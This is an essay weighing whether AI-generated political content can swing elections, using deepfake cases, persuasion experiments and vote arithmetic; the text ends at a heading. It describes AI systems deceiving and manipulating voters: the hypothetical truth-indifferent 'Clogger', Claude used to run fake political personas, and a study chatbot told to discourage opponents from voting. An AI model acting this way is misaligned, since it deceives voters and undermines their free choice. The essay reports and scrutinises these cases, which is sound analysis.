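# Whether AI-generated political content can change election results, and the 2028 US presidential election as a test

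## The prediction of an AI election, and what it takes to change a result

AI-generated political content is text, audio, images, video or live conversation that an AI system produces to influence a vote. It includes static messages, such as ads, letters and posts, which stay the same however the recipient reacts. It also includes written or spoken conversations between voters and chatbots, which are programs built on large language models (software trained on large amounts of text to produce language). Deepfakes, another kind, are AI-made audio or video of a real person appearing to say or do something they did not.

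Since 2023, several prominent writers have predicted that AI-generated political content would soon decide who wins elections. To do that, the content has to hold the attention of enough voters, persuade them, and have a net effect larger than the winner's margin over the runner-up. A deepfake that fools everyone who watches it does not change the result if hardly anyone watches, and a tool that moves ten thousand votes toward a candidate is not enough in a state the candidate would otherwise lose by fifty thousand.

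### The predictions

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of social media and AI, said in talks in spring 2023 that "2024 will be the last human election" and that afterwards "whoever has the greater compute power will win". Compute power is the processing capacity on which AI systems run. *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, a piece in the newsletter The Connector that is hostile to both men, quotes their reasoning at length. They argued that laws, nations, religions and friendships all depend on language, so society has no defence against a machine that can produce persuasive language. They compared this to a "zero-day vulnerability", a software flaw that attackers can exploit before anyone has a fix. Campaigns already tested a few messages against one another, but Harris and Raskin predicted that AI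 would write the messages itself, make images and video to go with them, and test versions across the entire population. They also expected it to run bots that would spend six years building a relationship with each voter solely to persuade them.

The newsletter's rebuttal is that Harris and Raskin credit tools with power that belongs to states and corporations, and that the problems they blame on social media predate it. That is a fair criticism of their account of history, but it doesn't settle whether a bot could change someone's vote if it had six years to do so.

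Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and the author of *Sapiens*, set a later date. The entry *Yuval Noah Harari* in Boys Who Cried AI, an online catalogue of dated AI forecasts, quotes him as calling it "quite likely" that in the 2028 presidential election "AIs will already play a bigger role than humans". The catalogue dates the line to 2024 and credits a Guardian interview, so the wording here is second-hand. "Role" is also vague enough to cover anything from drafting leaflets to choosing the strategy.

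Harari explained the mechanism he had in mind in a public conversation with Raskin in October 2024, which the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024) transcribes. He described democracy as a group of people standing together and talking. Robots then join the group and speak loudly, persuasively and with emotion, and nobody can tell which speakers are human. Later that month he told the podcaster Rich Roll that intimacy is "the ultimate weapon" for winning someone's vote, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024). He argued that Hitler could command a country's attention by forcing it to listen to his speeches on the radio, but no technology then existed for mass-producing intimacy. Software that studies a person's moods for months might make that possible.

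Archon Fung, a political scientist, and Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, both at Harvard, worked out the most detailed scenario. They started from a Senate hearing in May 2023 at which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he worried about language models that persuade voters one on one. In *How AI could take over elections*, Fung and Lessig (2024) imagine a machine called Clogger whose only objective is to maximise its client's chance of winning. Clogger writes messages for each voter individually, whereas a conventional campaign places a fairly small number of advertisements. It improves its messages by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program acts, observes what worked and adjusts. It also converses with each voter throughout the campaign, so that each message takes account of that person's earlier replies.

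Some of Clogger's tactics would not look like campaigning. It might bury the opponent's messages under sports news for fans who lean toward the opponent, or time an off-putting advertisement, such as one for incontinence products, to arrive alongside the opponent's. Its objective does not include telling the truth, and nobody can inspect its strategy. A rival campaign would feel compelled to buy its own machine, "Dogger", and the presidency would go to the client of the better one. Fung and Lessig conclude that in this case a machine would have won the election, even though the speeches, voting and counting took place as usual.

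Fung and Lessig's argument depends on a machine like Clogger working, and their essay offers no evidence that one would. To illustrate the disclosure they want voters to see, they invent a label stating that a message will raise the recipient's chance of voting for a candidate by 0.0002%. The figure is not an estimate, but at that rate one message to each of 100 million voters would yield about 200 votes nationwide. To change a result, Clogger would need to send far more messages or much more persuasive ones.

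Commentators have called one election after another the "first AI election". Nancy Gibbs, who directs Harvard's Shorenstein Center on media and politics, said history would look back on 2024 that way, as Harvard Magazine (2023) reported. Two years later, Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) called the widespread fear of AI manipulation in the 2024 race "rather quaint". The historian Jill Lepore then applied the phrase to 2026, in a Financial Times article quoted by the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, partly because voters were asking chatbots how to vote. Axios' *We're headed toward the first true AI election*, published the same summer, is illustrated with a drawing of a 2028 campaign button. The label has no defined threshold, so it can fit any year, unlike a prediction that a vote count can prove wrong.

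### From a persuaded voter to a changed result

Suppose candidate B leads candidate A by 504 votes to 500. If three of B's voters switch to A, A wins by 503 to 501. Each switch takes a vote from B and gives one to A, so it moves the margin by two. If A's campaign instead turns out three supporters who had planned to stay home, B still wins, 504 to 503. Each added vote moves the margin by only one, so A would need five of them to win. Discouraging one of B's supporters from voting also moves the margin by one.

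These are the two routes to a different result, persuasion and turnout. For persuasion, the arithmetic is:

**change in margin = 2 × people contacted × take-up × share who switch × persistence − the opponent's equivalent**

*People contacted* are the voters who see or receive something from a campaign. *Take-up* is the share of them who engage with it, by watching the advertisement, reading the letter or answering the chatbot. *Share who switch* is the share of those engaged voters who move to the sender's candidate straight afterwards, minus the share the message drives away. *Persistence* is the share of that immediate effect that remains weeks later, when people vote. The opponent's equivalent is the same product calculated for the other side.

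A small example with ordinary advertising, in a state with two serious candidates:

| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Voters contacted | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Take-up | 50% | 50% |
| Share who switch | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Persistence | 20% | 20% |
| Votes switched on election day | 700 | 560 |
| Effect on the margin | 1,400 | 1,120 |

Campaign A gains a net 280 votes. The 0.7% comes from a large set of experiments described below, and the other inputs are illustrative. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, so a net gain of 280 would not have changed the result even there.

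The formula overestimates the effect in two ways. The factor of two is right only for voters who leave the main rival, since a voter who was undecided or favoured a minor party adds only one vote to the margin. The formula also assumes that everyone contacted goes on to vote. For a turnout campaign, the factor of two does not apply, and the share who vote only because of the contact replaces the share who switch. Such a campaign also loses votes when it brings out the opponent's supporters. If 80 of every 100 people it brings out support its candidate and 20 support the opponent, its net gain is 60 votes, not 100.

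Because the factors multiply, a low value for any one of them shrinks the whole product. A chatbot that is three times as persuasive as an advertisement, but engages only a tenth as many people, moves less than a third as many votes. The subtraction at the end matters just as much, and it is a problem for the Clogger story. If Clogger and Dogger are equally good and reach equally many people, their effects cancel out and the result is the same as it would have been without them. AI could write every message in a race, and so play the "bigger role" of Harari's forecast, without changing the winner. The Harris and Raskin version requires one side to have the better machine and that advantage to turn into votes.

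### How researchers measure persuasion

Researchers measure an advertisement's effect by randomly assigning people to see it or not, as in a drug trial. Comparing viewers with non-viewers without random assignment works poorly, because campaigns choose whom to target and people choose what to watch. With random assignment and enough people, the two groups will be alike in everything else, so a later difference between them is the effect of the advertisement.

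A survey experiment does this with paid participants, who see or discuss something and then answer questions about their views. It is fairly cheap. Because the researchers put the content in front of participants, it measures the effect on people who are paying attention, which is the share who switch in the formula. A field experiment assigns people in ordinary life. A campaign might take a list of 10,000 voters, send canvassers to a random half, and survey everyone later. Most of the people visited will not open the door.

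The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, including those it never reached. If a quarter of the assigned voters have the conversation, and it raises support among them by four percentage points, the intent-to-treat effect is one point. (A rise from 48% to 50% is two percentage points.) Because this effect already accounts for take-up, it is the more realistic number for a campaign with a budget. Multiplying a survey experiment's result by the whole electorate assumes 100% take-up.

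Some studies ask for ratings on a scale rather than a vote. Because scales differ, researchers often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread, so that they can be compared. These effects do not convert directly into votes, because a voter can warm slightly to a candidate and still vote for the other one.

The effects that matter in close elections are small enough to be hard to detect with any of these methods. In an evenly split electorate, an experiment with 10,000 people in each group has a margin of error of about 1.4 points on the difference between them, twice the 0.7 points in the example above. A simple design needs about 80,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.7 points reliably. Researchers reduce that number by asking people how they plan to vote both before and after the experiment, but a finding of "no effect" still usually means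 that any effect was too small for the study to detect.

### What conventional campaigning achieves

The 0.7 comes from 59 randomised experiments on television advertising, which Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published in 2020. They ran the experiments week by week during the 2016 presidential campaign, with 49 real advertisements and 34,000 participants. Some participants watched campaign advertisements, others watched a commercial for car insurance, and all then answered questions about the candidates. On average, a campaign advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 on a five-point scale. It moved the intended vote by about 0.7 of a percentage point, too little for the researchers to distinguish from zero. The effects varied little between attack and promotional advertisements, between early and late ones, or between viewers in battleground states and those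 elsewhere. This lack of variation counts against the hope, common among campaign professionals, that a weak average hides a few very effective advertisements.

These participants had agreed to watch and answered within minutes. Field experiments find smaller effects. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and again found an average of zero. Zero is their best estimate for general elections, where candidates of different parties face each other, so effects too small to detect remain possible.

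The researchers did find exceptions. Contact a few months before the election could shift opinions measured immediately afterward, but according to Mother Jones's account of the findings, the effect had worn off by Election Day and may even have reversed. Persistence in the formula is near zero for this kind of contact.

The other exception came from Working America, a labour organisation that sends canvassers door to door. It ran experiments early in the campaign to find groups of voters who were open to persuasion, then concentrated on them. Follow-up studies found those voters still persuadable up to Election Day. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this brought 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition, which is a large gain by the standards of the field. This is the result most favourable to Fung and Lessig,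 since Clogger would also test on real voters and redirect its effort, but continuously and without canvassers. However, the result is from one state, and the gain came from knowing whom to talk to. It is not evidence that a machine could find such voters where they are scarce, or that it would do as well as a person on the doorstep.

Campaign messages have an average effect close to zero in a presidential race partly because, by the autumn, most voters know both candidates and can infer most of what a message would tell them from the party label. Mother Jones summarized Kalla and Broockman's findings as showing that party cues are so strong in a partisan general election that nothing else works. Voters have also heard most of the arguments. *On or off topic?*, an article on targeted political advertising, draws on the same research to argue that voters face so many campaign messages before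 election day that one more hardly registers. The other side is also campaigning, so a voter in a battleground state sees replies to an advertisement that a participant in a survey experiment would see unanswered. Messages therefore have more room to work in a primary, a referendum or an obscure judicial race, where voters know less and the party label is missing or no help. Evidence that an AI tool moves votes in one of those races would not show that it could do so in a presidential election.

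The best reason not to treat an average effect of zero as conclusive is that it can hide effects on particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, a 2026 study whose title gives its finding, notes that research on digital campaigns tends to report the average across everyone and often finds no effect. It cites a large field experiment on social media campaigning that found no average effect on turnout but clear differences between subgroups. This matters most for efforts to change turnout, which don't require changing anyone's mind about the candidates. Microtargeting, which fits a message to each recipient's known traits, could help a campaign bring out its own likely supporters, or keep the opponent's at home, without affecting anyone else. The national average would barely change, but the effect on the margin in one close state could be larger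 than the 280 votes of the advertising example, with each person who turned out or stayed home changing the margin by one vote.

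## Fake recordings and fake accounts in elections since 2023

Since 2023, AI-made recordings of politicians have appeared in the last days before several votes, and commentators have credited at least one of them with changing the result. Like an advertisement's, a fake's effect on the result depends on how many voters it reaches, how much it persuades them and how close the race is. That effect is harder to measure in a real election, because nobody assigns voters at random to hear a fake.

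### Slovakia, September 2023

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a video began to circulate in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a well-known journalist, Monika Tódová. The conversation never happened, and the video showed only a still picture of the two with subtitles and poor-quality audio. Šimečka's party then lost to Smer, led by Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Within two months, The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated as fact that the fake had swung the vote.

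*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reconstructs how the fake recording spread. Someone created the video shortly after 10 a.m. on 28 September. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his Telegram channel from a hidden account. Around 3 p.m. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it twice on Facebook. The police warned about fake recordings an hour later, and the news agency AFP published a fact-check shortly before 10 p.m. The video drew more than 100,000 views on Facebook, about 50,000 of them on Marček's posts, as well as 30,000 on one Instagram post and 13,000 on Harabin's channel. Investigators could not trace it beyond the hidden account, so its maker is unknown. The same day, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of fixing the election for Šimečka's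 party. The interior ministry's head of countering hybrid threats saw similarities between the accusation and the video but said he could not prove a connection.

Smer won 22.9% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0%, a gap of about 148,000 votes. To close that gap, the video would have had to move 74,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. If it only kept Šimečka's supporters at home or sent them to smaller parties, it would have had to sway all 148,000, more than the 143,000 recorded views. Those views include some repeat viewings but leave out TikTok, YouTube, chain emails and private messages, which may have spread the video much further. Even if the true audience was five times the recorded one and the video was ten times as persuasive as the television advertisement with the 0.7-point effect, it would have shifted the margin by about 100,000 votes, two-thirds of the gap.

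The exit polls that showed Progressive Slovakia ahead on election night are weak evidence that the video swung the result, though people usually cite them. Pollsters conduct exit polls after people have voted, so anyone whom the video had turned against Šimečka would already have voted accordingly. The gap between the exit polls and the count therefore cannot be the video's effect. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) points instead to distrustful Fico supporters, who were less willing to talk to pollsters. The director of one polling firm admitted a mistake.

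Polls taken before the vote can't show whether the video changed the result either. Smer had led most of them for months, and Progressive Slovakia drew level only near the end. Any change between the last poll and the result could reflect late decisions, polling error or other events that week as well as the video. The video came out during the pre-election silence, when Slovak media may not discuss the campaign, so it was harder to rebut and no new poll could track its effect. The evidence lacks a comparison group of similar voters who did not come across the video.

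De Nadal and Jančárik attribute Fico's win to conditions that long predate the clip. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and over half believed claims that elections were being manipulated. This distrust made the fake easy to believe, but a person who already thought the election was rigged against Fico was unlikely to be planning to vote for Šimečka. The most plausible route to a large effect is therefore turnout. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper from early 2024, argues that the audio mobilised disenchanted voters, but describes its analysis as speculative for lack of data.

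### New Hampshire, January 2024

The best-known American case was an attempt to lower turnout. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters got an automated call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It told them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both. According to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, fined the political consultant Steve Kramer, he wrote the script and an acquaintance, a magician who received $150, made the recording with commercial voice software. The calls went to a list of likely Democratic voters and displayed a phone number linked to a former state party chair, who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name. Kramer's contractor had placed 9,581 of the calls by 7:12 that evening.

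Biden, who was not on the ballot, won as a write-in by more than 50,000 votes. Even if each call had kept a different Biden supporter at home, he would still have won by more than 40,000. Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer cited the wide win as a reason to doubt that he had suppressed turnout at all, but a candidate can win easily and still lose votes to a trick. Unlike a change of mind, turnout is recorded in state files, so in principle researchers could compare Democrats who got the call with similar ones who did not.

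The FCC fined Kramer $6 million. Lingo Telecom, the company that carried the calls, settled for $1 million, half of what the regulator had sought (WBUR, 2024). In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. Kramer said that the calls were a warning about AI and his "one good deed this year", and that he would not pay the fine (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). In a civil suit, a federal court ruled against him by default, awarded damages to three voters and permanently barred him from similar calls, according to the League of Women Voters, which brought the case.

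Nobody repeated the fake calls on that scale in the 2024 campaign, which PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* gives as part of the reason they stood out. It also notes that the magician needed only 20 minutes and $1 to make the audio. If the cost of making the audio had been holding back such calls, there should have been many more of them. The price of placing the calls, fear of prosecution, and doubt about whether they work are more likely explanations for their rarity.

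### Romania, November 2024

Romania's 2024 presidential election, which people often cite as an AI election, is the only national election whose result a court has thrown out partly because of online manipulation. On 24 November, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, came first in the opening round with about 23%. He had declared no campaign spending. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence files on the campaign, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the round.

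The files describe around 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and one user who paid influencers $381,000 to promote Georgescu. They compare the methods to Russian operations elsewhere but offer no public proof that Russia directed the activity in Romania. Later that month the investigative site Snoop reported that the governing National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

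None of this requires AI-generated content. The videos that spread were largely real footage of Georgescu, promoted by coordinated accounts, paid promoters and TikTok's recommendation system. The court's ruling did refer to the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", which probably caused much of the confusion about AI's role. A language model may well have written some of the comments, but the case against the campaign did not depend on that, because the main charges were hidden coordination and hidden funding.

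The court did not estimate how many votes the accounts had moved, because it annulled the round over the fairness of the process. Georgescu reached the runoff with about 350,000 more votes than the third-placed candidate, but fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third. An effect too small for any poll to detect could have changed who qualified to face him, even if nobody intended it. Crowded first rounds and primaries, where small gaps decide who advances, are therefore more exposed to small effects than two-candidate finals. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won the rerun in May 2025, from which the authorities had barred Georgescu.

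### Ireland, October 2025

The fakes of 2023 and early 2024 were audio, some of it crude. On 21 October 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, an account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a fake video bulletin from the national broadcaster. An AI version of the newsreader announced that the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, had withdrawn, and an AI version of Connolly confirmed it. A correspondent then said that the election was cancelled and that her rival Heather Humphreys had won. Aidan O'Brien, who studies such videos at Dublin City University, called it "exceptionally good" in RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake*. The studio graphics and the pronunciation of names were correct, which suggested to him that the maker knew Irish politics well.

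Facebook users viewed a fake video of Catherine Connolly quitting Ireland's presidential race almost 30,000 times and shared it nearly 200 times in the 12 or so hours before Meta removed it, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Copies on X drew tens of thousands of views, as the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* reported. They stayed up, and X said it would label them as manipulated. Some commenters believed the video was real. The Electoral Commission flagged it to platforms the same evening through channels they had agreed on in advance.

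International IDEA's *Presidential Election, 24 October 2025* records that Connolly won with 63% of first preferences to Humphreys's 29%. Her lead of roughly 490,000 votes was many times the video's recorded views. A poll published the week before the video had put her on 38%, Humphreys on 20%, and Jim Gavin, who had stopped campaigning too late to leave the ballot, on 5%. Among respondents who named one of the three, the shares were 60%, 32% and 8%, compared with 63%, 29% and 7% in the election. The video therefore had no visible effect on Connolly's share, although the poll's margin of error would hide a shift of a point or two.

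Ireland also came closer than Slovakia to having the data for a proper test. *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026), from the country's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, describes an official panel study that interviewed the same 1,312 people at the start of the campaign, in election week and just after the vote. If the study asked who had seen the fake, researchers could compare those people with the rest, using answers from before its release. But the sample would include perhaps a few dozen viewers, so the comparison could detect only a very large effect.

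The content of the Irish fake also limited its power. Barry Scannell, a lawyer on the government's AI advisory council, told RTÉ that the video seemed so real that he checked the broadcaster's website and other news sites for the story. He learned that it was AI-made when he went back to the Facebook page it came from. Anyone can check a fake public event against other news, but not a fake private conversation like the Slovak one. RTÉ's article concludes that different content, a slower response or a release closer to polling day could have had a serious impact. That seems right for turnout, though a 34-point lead would have survived a large loss of votes.

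The quick removal was not typical of the campaign. Researchers from the Irish arm of the European Digital Media Observatory, a fact-checking and research network, flagged 85 items of electoral disinformation to platforms, which acted on 13, according to FuJo's *EDMO Ireland report examines if tech companies acted* (2026). The platforms acted on half of the AI-generated content the researchers reported. ISD's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), an investigation by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and an Irish partner group, found 43 election-related posts with AI-made media, only 14% of them labelled. Unlike the Connolly video, the great majority were of low quality, such as a clip of the candidates riding donkeys.

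### A campaign that used AI openly: Indonesia, 2024

Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom critics accuse of past human rights abuses, ran for president of Indonesia with AI-generated cartoon avatars that made him look cuddly. The campaign wanted voters to know the cartoons were its own, and they were not deepfakes because nobody could mistake them for recordings. Prabowo won in February 2024 with about 59% of the vote, enough to avoid a runoff.

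Prabowo Subianto won Indonesia's 2024 presidential election by an enormous margin, and his choice of running mate, the eldest son of the popular outgoing president, explains the win at least as well as his AI-generated avatars do. The avatars may have helped to soften his image, but illustrators could have drawn a friendly cartoon cheaply. The avatars probably reached far more voters than any of the fakes above, because the campaign had a legitimate reason to distribute them and the money to do so. Secret fakes do badly on reach. American campaigns have since openly used AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms.

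### What the counts of 2024 deepfakes show

Individual cases attract attention because they are unusual, so several groups tried to count them all. The most useful count is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists then at Princeton, examined all 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had recorded in elections around the world in 2024. For each one, they judged whether the maker meant to deceive and estimated what the same content would have cost without AI.

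Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no intent to deceive. These included a Californian candidate with laryngitis who used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists who used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve campaign material. Each of the 39 deceptive items could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, with an image editor, a video editor or a voice actor. One turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

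Cheap fakes, meaning deceptive media made with ordinary editing or a false caption, were far more common than AI-made fakes. The News Literacy Project found seven times as many of them as AI-made items in US election misinformation, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over 20 to one. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of an opposition leader's speech, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. In Britain, a 2015 clip of a Labour MP speaking in favour of migration spread in May 2024 as if it were new. Verdict noted that the clip was real, although it looked AI-made because her lips were out of sync with her words.

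Other counts are also low. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science, monitored the 2024 elections in Britain, France and the European Union and found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral: 16 in the British campaign and 11 in the other two. It found no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta said in December 2024 that AI-made content about elections, politics and social topics accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

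These numbers have two weaknesses as evidence about the future. They include only items that someone noticed, so they will miss competent fakes in private chats and text that no reader recognises as machine-written. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimate is also per item. A few hundred dollars is a trivial cost for one fake image, but it would be prohibitive to spend that much per message to send a different one to each of a million voters, which is the use Fung and Lessig worry about. The count is strong evidence against the idea that AI made a new kind of lie possible in 2024, but much weaker evidence about scale.

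Some researchers argue that making misinformation easier to produce won't do much to increase its influence, because people still have to see it and those who seek it out mostly agree with it already. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues the same from research on persuasion. It cites an experiment in which a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. If that many advertisements barely move a voter, one more video usually won't, whether a person or AI made it. The exception would be content that tells voters something new and damaging that they believe, as a fake confession might, but there is too little evidence on that kind of content to say how large its effect is.

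### Covert accounts run with AI

An advantage of scale from AI would most likely show up in fake accounts, since AI can write for thousands of them at once and reply to real people. AI companies are well placed to find operations that run fake accounts, because the operators use the companies' models. The companies have documented a number of these operations, which have so far reached small audiences.

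In April 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for several political clients in different countries. Claude wrote the posts and decided when each account should like, share or comment. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. The operators seemed to prefer accounts that would last and blend in. Two months later OpenAI reported that it had banned users, probably Russian, who were generating German-language posts around Germany's February 2025 election. Their Telegram channel had 1,755 subscribers and their X account about 27,000 followers, some of whom were presumably fake or abroad. Germany has about 60 million eligible voters.

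AI doesn't give a new account followers, and the cases that spread furthest relied on people who already had them. The Slovak video got its views from two politicians with established followings, and the Romanian operation paid influencers. *Slopaganda* (2025), a paper on propaganda made with generative AI, similarly argues that Elon Musk's repost of a fake Kamala Harris voice relied mainly on his enormous following. Prominent people willing to share a fake are at least as scarce as the means to produce it. De Nadal and Jančárik raise the related worry that politicians can share a deepfake while claiming to believe it is genuine.

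The low numbers are limited reassurance, because companies can report only the operations they catch, and a group that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers leaves no trace with any AI company. Views and followers are also the wrong measure for accounts that talk to people one at a time, so an operation that held private conversations with 50,000 swing voters would look like a failure by those measures. No documented case shows anyone doing this successfully, and whether it would work depends on how much a conversation with a chatbot changes a vote.

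### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help politicians who never use them, because as people learn that any recording may be fake, it gets easier to deny a real one. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend in 2019. In August 2024 Donald Trump said that Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd at her rally at Detroit's airport. The crowd was real, and reporters and thousands of attendees had photographed it.

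Researchers can test whether politicians benefit from dismissing true stories as misinformation more directly than they can test a deepfake's effect on an election, because they can assign the denial at random. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving a politician. Some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation, while others saw no response or a different one, such as an apology. The false denial raised support for the politician, compared with no response, when the report was text, but it did not reliably help when the report was video.

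The video result fits people's belief at the time that footage is hard to fake. Those experiments ended before convincing AI video was widely available, and the Connolly bulletin shows how much it has improved since. Video may therefore give less protection against false denials now, but the experiment would have to be rerun to find out. A denial can also succeed more easily than a deepfake, since it only has to give supporters a reason to stay. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with 194,000 participants in 40 countries, in which people were good at recognising false news but tended to doubt true news too much. A politician who falsely calls a recording a deepfake is appealing to that tendency.

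Counts of deepfakes don't include this effect, because the recording is real. The effect is probably modest in a presidential race, as it is for other messages, because most supporters would have stayed with their candidate through the scandal anyway. It could matter more in a primary, where a voter who believes the recording can switch to another candidate of the same party.

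## Experiments in which a chatbot argues for a candidate

Fake accounts that hold private conversations with voters can affect a result only if talking to a chatbot changes how people vote. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this during three national elections and one state referendum in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. They randomly assigned most participants to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, or for one side of the referendum, and asked for their views before and after the conversation. These are survey experiments, so they don't measure how many voters would choose to talk to such a chatbot outside a study.

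### The 2024 US presidential race

Between 22 August and 5 September 2024, 2,306 Americans completed the first experiment. They were recruited through Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, two platforms that pay people to take part in studies. The sample included 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump), estimated their chance of voting, and said how they would vote if the election were that day. Half then chose the policy issue that mattered most to them and half chose the personal quality that did, and all of them wrote a few sentences about their choice.

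The researchers fed those answers to a chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search the web. They instructed it to persuade the person politely and with facts. It was also to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote and the other candidate's supporters to stay home, for instance by arguing that one vote makes no difference. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes, participants answered the same questions again.

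The experiment compared people who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot to people who talked with a pro-Trump one, and nobody had a neutral conversation. The two groups ended up 2.9 points apart on the 100-point scale. Because the chatbots argued in opposite directions, each accounts for roughly half of that gap. People who started on the other side moved further than that average. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Harris after talking with her chatbot, and likely Harris voters moved about 1.5 points toward Trump after talking with his. Supporters of the chatbot's own candidate had little room to move, because many had already put themselves at 0 or 100. Likely Trump voters may have moved more than likely Harris voters because Harris had only recently become the nominee, while voters had had nine years to make up their minds about Trump, but the experiment can't confirm that.

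The question about how people would vote that day is a better guide to an election than the preference scale. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his share by 1.4. That is a net gain of one vote for every 47 people who talked to the Harris chatbot and one for every 71 who talked to the Trump chatbot. Counting only people who weren't already planning to vote for the chatbot's candidate makes the same effects look larger, at about one in 24 and one in 43.

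Comparing the two groups suggests that each chatbot lowered the other candidate's share by a little under one point, so the rest of its own candidate's gain must have come from people who had planned to abstain or vote for a third party, or who wouldn't say. The pro-Harris chatbot therefore moved the margin by about 3 points and the pro-Trump chatbot by a little over 2. Doubling each candidate's gain, as the persuasion formula does, would give 4.3 and 2.8.

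Each chatbot also raised its candidate's supporters' stated chance of voting by about 2.5 points out of 100, mainly among those who had not already said 100. Attempts to discourage opponents from voting failed, and their stated chance of voting instead rose by less than half a point.

### What remained six weeks later

In October and early November the researchers surveyed 1,936 of the participants again, on average 41 days after the conversation. They compared how far each person's views had moved by then with how far they had moved immediately after the conversation. About 34% of the change in candidate preference remained. If everyone who skipped the second survey had gone back to their original view, the figure would be 25%.

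This estimate is weaker evidence than the immediate results because it doesn't rely on the random assignment. It shows that people whose preferences shifted tended to keep their new preferences, whatever the cause, and some may have shifted because writing out their views made them think. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. At the second survey, the gap between them on the preference scale was 26% of its original size, too small to distinguish from zero. Lin and colleagues respond that a smaller effect in a smaller sample is hard to detect, and in their simulations the simple comparison often missed a real effect. That defence is reasonable, and the two estimates are not far apart. The stated votes are harder to interpret. The gap in support for Harris was still 3 points, about the same as at first, while the gap in support for Trump had fallen from 2.2 points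 to zero. Both later figures have margins of error of about 2.5 points.

Even 25% persistence is more than Kalla and Broockman's field experiments found for contact months before an election, whose effects had mostly worn off by Election Day. The persistence estimate also already reflects some competition from other messages, because the intervening weeks included a televised debate and heavy advertising. If one-third of the effect persists, the pro-Harris chatbot's effect on the margin shrinks from 3 points to 1, and only among people who talked to it. To gain one point in a state, a campaign would need to hold the conversation with every voter there while its opponent did nothing similar.

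### Canada and Poland, 2025

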